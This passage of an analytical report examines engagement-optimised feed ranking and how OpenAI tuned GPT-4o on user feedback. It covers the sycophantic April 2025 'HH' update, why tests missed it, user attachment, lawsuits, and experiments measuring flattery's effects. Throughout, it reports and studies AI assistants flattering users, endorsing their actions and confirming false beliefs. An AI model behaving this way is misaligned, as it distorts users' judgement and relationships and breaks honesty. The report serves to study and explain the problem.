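The same research partnership also tested ranking itself, by giving some Facebook and Instagram users a mostly chronological feed for three months in 2020. Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the trials reports that time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. In an earlier internal Facebook test, the drop was 3% after ten days and still growing, another case in which a short test would have caught only part of the effect.

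The chronological feed also contained worse material. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and by 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, users kept on a mostly chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts a day. This is probably because the ordinary feeds used quality scores as well as predicted engagement, and switching to chronological order weakened or removed both. The trials therefore show that ranking by time alone is not a safe substitute, but they can't show what would happen if a platform replaced engagement with something better.

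Broad attitudes hardly changed, and the chronological feed had no significant effect on hostility between supporters of different parties.

An experiment could easily miss a small effect on mood. The Facebook deactivation experiment had roughly 5,400 people in one group and 14,500 in the other, which implies a standard error of about 0.016 standard deviations. If a better ranking did half as much good as leaving Facebook, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, an experiment of that size would miss it about half the time. A ranking could do more good than leaving, since a very good feed may be better than no feed, but it would have to improve people's lives more than any ranking change in these trials did.

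### What users say they want

YouTube's star ratings and Facebook's "worth your time" survey were attempts to rank posts by what people say instead of what they do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on the same people's feeds. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all of the posts in random order and reported how each one made them feel, whether it was political and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

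Twitter's engagement ranking chose posts that expressed more anger than the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations. Readers felt angrier too, by 0.27, and slightly happier, by 0.12. The political posts it chose were more hostile to the other side and left readers with a lower opinion of it. Overall, people wanted to see the ranking's choices very slightly more than the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they wanted its choices less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so for political posts their behaviour conflicted with their answers.

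The researchers then built a third feed from the same twenty or so posts. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring posts. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and less partisanship than Twitter's selection.

The selection based on stated preferences was also more one-sided. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing posts by the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from their opinions after seeing Twitter's selection. YouTube had faced a similar problem with viewers who sincerely give high ratings to videos claiming the moon landing was faked. People may well prefer not to hear from their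 opponents, and a system that ranks by stated preferences will then show them fewer of their opponents' posts.

A small change in the rule reduced this problem. Suppose someone wants six of the twenty posts, rejects five and is indifferent to nine. The feed then has four places left for those nine, and the researchers had filled such places at random. Filling them instead with the posts least hostile to the other side gave the user's preferences the same weight, and it sharply reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided.

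The main limitation is that nobody used this third feed. Participants' feelings after reading single posts are evidence, but they don't show whether people would return to such a feed or feel better after a month of it. The researchers also had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement. A platform could search millions of posts and might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

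*CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested stated preferences by letting real users type what they wanted, such as films with the mood of "Her" but not about AI. The system predicts how well each film fits the request and adds that prediction, weighted, to the usual engagement score. Nineteen users of the film-rating site Letterboxd felt more satisfied and more in control with this system than with ordinary filters, and engagement did not fall. The study wasn't designed to measure wellbeing and was far too small to do so.

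A tool like this also helps only the people who use it, and few people change such settings. According to a Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to opt in. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. The platform's choice of default therefore matters much more than the control.

### Reminders to sleep

The Chinese short-video platform whose celebrity sleep reminders raised late-night use by 14.75% did not change its ranking objective. The campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the average user was shown each day. Luo and colleagues tracked the effect for eight weeks after the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks and then returned to normal, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

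The study attributes the rise to what the recommender learned from viewers' reactions to the clips. Luo and colleagues argue that it would not have learned this from routine use, because it was in an "inaction zone". If its first estimate of someone's interest in a kind of video is too low, it shows few such videos and gets too few reactions to correct the estimate.

Some of the evidence supports this account. People who never opened the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. did not change their behaviour. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change either. The kinds of video that gained the most in the recommendations tended to be ones that fans of celebrity videos already watched.

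Other findings fit less well. Games' share of recommendations rose 3.9% over the eight weeks after the campaign, while celebrity entertainment's rose only 0.6%. People also became more likely to watch what they were shown in almost every category. The researchers think the system had learned to pick better videos within each category, but they can't rule out that the clips made viewers like the app more. They expected the effect to be largest for people who had been seeing a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates lean that way, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

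The paper estimates that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder only because of the experiment. Their true proportional rise was smaller, because the 93% is relative to the average user's late-night use, and about a third of the sample never opened the app at night. Anyone who saw a reminder through the campaign was by definition using the app at night, so they started from a higher baseline.

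It is unclear from the feed's new mix whether users' lives got better or worse. Games and astrology gained share, books lost 2.4% of theirs, and the study didn't measure sleep or wellbeing.

### What counts as long-term value

Many platforms now use signals beyond engagement. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using surveys about individual posts. Several said that at least one model predicting survey answers also predicted long-term retention, although others did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this. Participants generally believed that many kinds of quality score raise retention in the long run, as results from the Facebook group with fewer quality terms suggest.

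Overall feelings about a product are much harder to shift. Even large changes to Facebook's product generally had no significant effect on survey answers about whether people were satisfied or thought the company cared about them. An internal document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

The best evidence that the companies' changes made users better off is for particular harms, which are easier to change than general wellbeing. In 2020 Instagram found, by comparison with a holdout group, that recent product changes had made the bullying users reported less severe but no less common. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works", because it could protect teenagers from unwanted contact with strangers but found it very difficult to raise their general wellbeing. A narrow change can matter a great deal to the people it reaches,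 since an average improvement of 1% may be a 10% improvement for a tenth of users. YouTube, for example, once adjusted its recommender to show fewer "unhealthy" videos to the 5% of users who saw the most of them.

Denton and colleagues at Google argue that the move to "long-term value" in recommenders has mostly meant retention or sustained engagement, which companies treat as a sign of satisfaction. Their paper is a perspective with no new data, and its claim is a little too broad, because YouTube's current system optimizes first for predicted satisfaction and keeps other measures above a minimum.

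But the workshop's account of the industry largely supports the claim. The typical metrics that Cunningham and colleagues list for the four levels of decision are clicks, views, daily users, revenue and quality scores. The list doesn't include satisfaction or wellbeing. Platforms often use a survey in ranking partly because it predicts who will come back. Facebook went ahead with demoting posts that users called "bad for the world" only in a version that did not reduce sessions.

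Retention is a better guide to wellbeing than clicks, because people do eventually leave services that waste their time, but it can mislead. People who took the four-week break from Facebook in 2018 reported higher wellbeing and used Facebook much less afterwards. A team that judged changes by retention would have reversed a feed change with the same two effects.

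## How was ChatGPT tuned on user feedback, and why did its A/B tests miss the flattery?

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, joined OpenAI in 2022 after working at the consumer technology companies Dropbox and Instacart. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalls that this was controversial, because colleagues were used to judging a model by how impressive it was and asked why it mattered whether people used it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

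OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Inferring usefulness from return visits is no more reliable than inferring it from sessions, as Bing's team did, or from watch time, as YouTube did.

### Ratings, choices and return visits

OpenAI learns what users think of ChatGPT in three main ways.

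| Signal | What the user does | How OpenAI has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer | As a reward signal in training the April 2025 update, and in A/B tests |
| Side-by-side choice | Picks the better of two answers to the same question | In training GPT-4o, according to press reports, and in A/B tests |
| Patterns of use | Comes back the next day or week, or doesn't | In A/B tests |

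Neither OpenAI's posts nor the press reports describe training a model directly on return visits. Return visits can still affect the product, because OpenAI compares them across versions when it chooses which one to launch.

### The Chai experiment

Chai, a smaller company whose app lets people talk to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures, had already published an experiment on how much such signals can affect a chatbot's users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a language model they had trained further on novels and added a smaller model to score its replies. Each time a user wrote a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the smaller model picked the one to send. This method leaves the chatbot unchanged, unlike OpenAI's reinforcement learning, but both methods give users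 more of the kinds of replies that score highly.

The judge learned to score replies from earlier users' behavior. One version predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply rather than press a button for a different one. A third predicted whether the user would do both. Chai tested each version on a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no judge.

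| What the judge predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The gains are relative, so if 10% of users had still been active on day 30 without a judge, the best version would have kept about 13%. The uncertainty on each retention figure is around 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the first two rows could be partly chance. Even so, the judge that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. This may be because a confusing or provocative reply can prolong a conversation, while a request for a different reply is a fairly clear complaint.

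Irvine and colleagues also trained judges on star ratings. Of the replies users rated, 84% got the full four stars. A judge that selected for four-star replies lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error, but judges that avoided the lowest ratings lengthened them by 9% or 10%. Low ratings seem to provide most of the information, much as OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

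The paper is a rough preprint with "X%" in place of some results, and it contains no evidence that the extra conversation was good for anyone. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back. That assumption is defensible for an entertainment app, but it means that a lonely person's growing dependence on a character would count as a success.

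### Training on millions of choices

GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations from mid-2024 to August 2025, learned from users more directly. ChatGPT sometimes showed people two answers to the same question and asked which they preferred. According to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), it did this millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of the choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

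Early versions of 4o that relied heavily on these signals improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked them. Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because 4o had done so well with users.

When users prefer answers that score no higher on science tests, the answers may be more flattering, but they may also be clearer, shorter or better organised, which are good reasons to prefer them. A user's choice between two answers doesn't show the reason for it. Someone who asks for an opinion on a poem and picks the warmer reply may have found it more perceptive, or may have enjoyed the praise.

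People who worked on 4o credited it with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to a later Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in February 2026. This is the opinion of unnamed insiders, and the product was growing quickly anyway. OpenAI could check this claim against its A/B tests, but it has not published the results.

### HH and GG

For the April 2025 update, OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of 4o with slightly different training. They narrowed these to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave each to a small share of users. Users preferred the responses of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

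HH then went to a team called Model Behavior, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone and tests each new version by talking to it, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when the facts or the users' interests don't support it.

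OpenAI gives a milder account of the warning. It wrote that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and others said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. If the team had named the problem before launch, OpenAI overruled a specific and correct diagnosis. If the testers could describe only a vague unease, the company faced the harder decision of weighing a hunch against favourable numbers. In either case it went with the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

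The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a model with improved "intelligence and personality". Complaints started right away. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

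That previous version, from late March, was called GG inside OpenAI. The company told the public that its responses were "more balanced". But after HH launched, Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. They say OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved ChatGPT's maths, science and coding. GG stayed the default until August.

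GG's faults also help explain how HH passed its test. OpenAI presumably tested HH against GG, the current version. If the current version already flatters people, a candidate that flatters slightly more looks like a small change. A series of such changes could make a model much more flattering without any one test showing a large difference.

### Why the update flattered

OpenAI explained the failure twice within about a week. In the shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. The longer one, dated 2 May, discusses the training.

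The update combined several changes, including the new reward signal from thumbs clicks, memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and memory sometimes made the effect worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the teams that investigated similarly concluded that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

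An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that OpenAI scores each reply with two signals, and *w* is the weight on thumbs:

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score

Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a weak business idea. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on thumbs (w) | Reward for the candid reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
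|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The candid reply earns the higher reward until *w* reaches one third, and even a slightly higher reward is enough to change the model's behaviour. Suppose two separate training adjustments each add 0.2 to *w*. Both look harmless when tested one at a time, but together they make flattery the better-rewarded answer. OpenAI tests many small adjustments independently before combining them, and it wrote that each of the April changes had looked beneficial individually.

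### Why the tests missed it

The tests OpenAI ran before the A/B test mostly looked good because none of its launch-approval tests measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that work part of its process for approving releases. OpenAI has since changed that process.

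The A/B test measured things that flattery improves. People give a thumbs-up to praise, pick the warmer of two answers and may well return. Adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the result. A guardrail metric might have stopped the launch, but OpenAI would have had to choose a measure of flattery in advance.

Test users liked HH, but the public complained within hours. This is partly because the complaints came from the most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Another likely reason is that the public could compare responses. A person who hears that their idea is brilliant may believe it, but when thousands of people can post the ideas that ChatGPT called brilliant, the pattern is obvious and becomes a joke. Facebook's holdout similarly could not detect changes that reached users in both groups of the experiment.

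OpenAI withdrew HH within days, so it is unclear whether the model would eventually have lost users. The company's two explanations point to different remedies. If people tire of flattery, a longer test or a measure of long-term satisfaction would catch the problem. If many of them go on enjoying it, those measures would also favour the flattering model, and only a direct test for sycophancy would help. What happened later to 4o is evidence that at least some users do go on enjoying it.

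### Signs of attachment before April 2025

People were growing attached to 4o well before HH. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, dated December 2022 to November 2025. They used a neural network to find recurring topics and a language model to label the posts by topic. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025, the month of HH.

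For both topics, the upward trend began with the release of 4o in May 2024. The researchers then simulated a monitoring system that checked for growth each day, using only posts up to that date, and raised an alert when a topic grew significantly. It would have raised its first alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before HH.

That date depends on some choices made in hindsight. The researchers already knew that therapy was a topic worth watching, and the version of their system built only on posts from ChatGPT's first months never raised an alert. Their method for dating changes in a trend was also limited to twelve OpenAI release dates. OpenAI had introduced memory a month before 4o, and Dai and colleagues don't claim to have shown that 4o caused the rise.

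The posts don't show that people came to harm either. A fifth of the posts about therapy also described how ChatGPT had helped, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Reddit's users are younger, more male and better educated than the public, and they post what they think is worth posting. An OpenAI study estimated that just 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about companionship or social or emotional issues. Still, the public forum contained information about attachment, which OpenAI's ratings and return visits did not separate from ordinary satisfaction. The safety document OpenAI published for 4o in August 2024 has a section on emotional reliance, so the company was aware of the risk.

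### Taking 4o away

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and at the same time tried to retire 4o. Users protested so strongly that Altman restored 4o for paying customers within days. Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts complaining about the change in the first week, 27% of all posts on the forum. At least 30.5% of those complaints involved emotional engagement, a far larger share than among conversations in ordinary use.

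GPT-5 was probably safer than 4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But in October Turley told all employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users. According to four people with access to the company's Slack, he declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. That goal uses much the same measure that had favoured HH, although a company can meet it without flattering anyone, by attracting new users or answering questions better.

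In early December Altman went further and declared a "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3 model, as Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune. Schechner and colleagues write that he told the company to put ChatGPT's popularity first and pause side projects, including its video generator Sora, for eight weeks. *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, by Tangermann, reports that the memo called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should lead LM Arena, a public ranking based on which of two models' answers users prefer. Tangermann infers that the company was willing to make its models more sycophantic to gain users. The quoted parts of the memo do not state this, but they do show that seven months after HH, Altman wanted more weight on the kind of signal that had trained 4o.

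OpenAI finally retired 4o in ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It publicly attributed the decision to dwindling traffic, with only 0.1% of users choosing the model each day. People briefed on the decision said that in internal meetings, officials also cited the company's difficulty containing the model's potential for harm.

The 0.1% is a poor measure of how many people preferred 4o, because only customers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. Meta had seen how much a default matters when it hid like counts. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that 0.1% was about 100,000 people, while the Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands.

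Some of them were grieving. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that 4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and that getting rid of it was "evil". More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and some users tried to build copies of the model at home. But the Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and says most involve 4o. Both groups came forward because of what had happened to them, so their accounts don't show how 4o affected the average user. Altman has acknowledged both, calling 4o a model that "some users really love" and that caused others harm they didn't want.

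### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and the complaint alleges it became his "confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. His parents say OpenAI could have detected and stopped the conversations, as it does when users ask for copyrighted material. After the suit, OpenAI said its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

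More suits followed, and in November 2025 lawyers asked a court to handle eight of them together. Five alleged wrongful death, of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By the time a San Francisco judge granted the request in early 2026, there were 12 cases, or 13 by the Journal's count. In July plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen claims could soon become 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Swift expects the litigation to last for years.

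The plaintiffs argue that the flattery was a design defect. They say that ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed the product out without enough safety testing. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service". If the court agrees, product liability law may not apply (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). In a separate case against Character.AI, which offers chatbot characters, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. The Los Angeles jury had taken a similar view of Instagram and YouTube.

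In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, continue a suit alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The judge decided only that the case could run alongside a state suit on his mother's behalf, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Seven families have also sued over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Their main complaint, which has less to do with flattery, is that OpenAI did not report the attacker to the authorities after flagging her account, Michigan Public (2026) reports.

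State governments have also sued OpenAI, first Florida in June 2026 and then the attorneys general of eight more states on 14 October. They mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to raise engagement, and compares this to earlier claims against social media companies.

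The known facts support only part of that allegation. OpenAI used return visits to choose between versions, and launched HH partly because users came back to it more. Nothing OpenAI or its employees have described shows that anyone set out to make people dependent, and the company withdrew HH within days. The known facts also don't settle whether ChatGPT caused any particular death. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. Among that many users, many would have had such crises without ChatGPT, and neither figure has a comparison group.

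Court proceedings may produce better evidence. Lawsuits made Meta's deactivation study public, and OpenAI's A/B results for HH and GG would show how much each version changed ratings, return visits and time spent. On the day the eight states sued, lawyers also filed a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* on 1 December 2026, the families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

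## Do ratings and return visits diverge from users' interests in studies of AI assistants?

OpenAI's A/B test of HH, the flattering April 2025 version of GPT-4o, measured whether people liked the model and came back to it, but not how it affected their judgement or relationships. Several later experiments have tried to measure both. In most of them, researchers instruct GPT-4o to agree with people or to push back, randomly assign each participant to one version, and then ask about the conversation and the participant's life. Random assignment allows causal conclusions, but the participants are paid volunteers using a research copy of the model, who may behave differently from ChatGPT's customers. Records from real assistants cover actual customers but provide only correlations.

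### Do people rate flattery higher?

People asking for personal advice often can't tell good advice from pleasant advice, so their ratings may diverge from their interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorse what users have done. On 3,027 general advice questions, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than the Reddit users and professional columnists who had answered the same questions. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average.

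The 51% is less striking than it looks, because a model choosing at random would have sided with the poster half the time. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models had to reply with one of two verdicts, and every post had the same correct answer. The comparison with human advisers is better evidence. It counts only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, which were under a third of the typical model's replies, but the researchers found the same pattern when they counted in other ways.

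They then ran three experiments, with 2,405 people in all, to test how approval affects the person receiving it. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute adapted from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the second of these, the researchers also told half the participants that a human had written the reply. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers told the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

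| What participants rated | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, human or AI adviser (801 people) | Own dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

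In each experiment, people preferred the replies that made them less willing to make amends. The replies also affected the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, with 75% apologising or admitting fault after a disapproving reply and 50% after an approving one. The effects on judgement were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they had already made up their minds.

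These results suggest that asking users whether a reply was honest wouldn't help an assistant's maker much, although YouTube improved on its early measures by asking viewers better questions. On a trust scale that included the items "is truthful" and "has integrity", people who talked to the approving model about their own conflicts rated it 9% higher than the other group rated the disapproving model. The two groups used words like "objective" and "fair" for their models about equally often. Telling people that the adviser was an AI lowered their opinion of it, but the reply changed their judgement by about as much as when they thought a human had written it.

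The experiments compared approving replies with condemning ones and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. This makes the results harder to interpret. Participants whose assistant called their behaviour morally unacceptable may have disliked its harshness, and might have been just as happy with an even-handed reply as with a flattering one. In the imagined disputes, readers had agreed that the person was in the wrong, so the disapproving reply was probably more accurate. In the live experiment, nobody knew who was at fault and the disapproving model disapproved of everyone, so it may have criticised some people who had nothing to apologise for.

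*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, instructed to support the user's views, with a neutral version. Because GPT-4o tends to validate people without being asked to, a model removed any validating language from the neutral version's draft replies. In one experiment, 391 people each discussed a personal problem with one version. They rated the sycophantic version 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making them feel valued. The two versions did equally well on practical advice and new perspectives.

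In another experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled versions of an AI assistant: one that flattered the user, one that was neutral and one that challenged the user's reasoning. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful, which suggests that they knew roughly what they were choosing.

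Part of the harm seems to disappear, though, when flattery is compared with a neutral model. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 1,099 people to discuss a conflict once with the flattering or the neutral model. Those who got flattery did not blame the other person more and were no worse at seeing the other side. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But some of the gap in the earlier experiments may have come from the disapproving model making people more apologetic, in addition to any effect the approving model had in making them less so.

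None of these experiments measured actual return visits. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they expected to do, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked them to choose a model at the end of a session. Chai's thirty-day test did measure retention, but not whether users were better off.

### Thumbs clicks on a real assistant

Customers of a real assistant show a similar pattern in their ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They had a Claude model grade 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three ways in which an assistant could leave someone less in charge of their own life:

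- It could distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming that a neighbour is spying on them.
- It could make moral judgements on their behalf, such as ruling that a partner is "toxic".
- It could take over decisions and actions that ought to express the user's own values, such as writing every message in a courtship.

The grades measure the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows the user's values. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe problem, a distorted picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about writing software.

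Sharma and colleagues separately analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was the same across subjects, so it doesn't arise merely because people who talk about relationships rate more generously than people who write code.

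In conversations where the harm seemed to have happened already, the share of thumbs-up was above average when the user had visibly come to believe something false, but well below average when the user had acted on the assistant's decision or moral judgement. The difference probably comes from regret. Users who sent a message Claude had drafted sometimes came back to say things like "it wasn't me", and they could mark the conversation down. A person who has adopted a conspiracy theory doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. In one group of about fifty conversations from the December sample, users had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of beliefs Claude had confirmed, and most of them still held those beliefs.

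Ratings therefore seem to pick up the harms that users have noticed by the time they give a rating. YouTube's surveys had the same weakness, but an assistant can also add to a false belief with every reply. In most of the conversations with potential for distorted beliefs, the problem grew worse as the exchange went on.

These are correlations, and they have several limitations. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The grader matched human labels to within one level in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a grader could pass that check while often confusing mild with moderate, the distinction the analysis depends on.

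Sharma and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection, that people may simply want to hand over some decisions. A patient who lets a doctor choose a treatment accepts a potential for harm but usually isn't harmed. If most of the flagged conversations were like that, a high approval rate would mean that people asked for a decision, got one, and were right to be pleased. The grades can't distinguish these users from those who will later regret the decision. The thumbs data are therefore good evidence that the problem doesn't show up in approval ratings, but much weaker evidence that users prefer being harmed.

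### What happens over weeks?

One conversation is unlikely to change how someone feels about their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues' longest study followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to the flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters from a list of 16. The researchers wrote the list around doubtful choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could do some harm.

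The flattering version did well on the measures a company usually watches. Compared with the neutral group, its users felt more understood in each conversation, found it more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the model kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to close friends and family.

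People who used the flattering assistant were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move the median person to about the 42nd percentile. Both groups spent as much time with other people. The researchers' explanation is that people had started comparing the humans in their lives with the assistant. The neutral group felt better understood by those humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but in the flattery group the gap was only 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, the smaller gap accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This explanation is less certain than the drop itself because the study did not randomise the size of the gap.

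The fall in social satisfaction also calls for some caution. It was one of many outcomes, and the researchers had registered it in advance as exploratory. They found no effect on mood or on two of the main outcomes, feeling understood by other people and intellectual humility. The study compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one, so it measured what flattery adds and gives little evidence about whether using an assistant is good or bad for people. Participants also earned a bonus for completing all 12 conversations, on topics the researchers had picked because flattery would be risky there. Someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for spreadsheets has had much less exposure to this kind of flattery.

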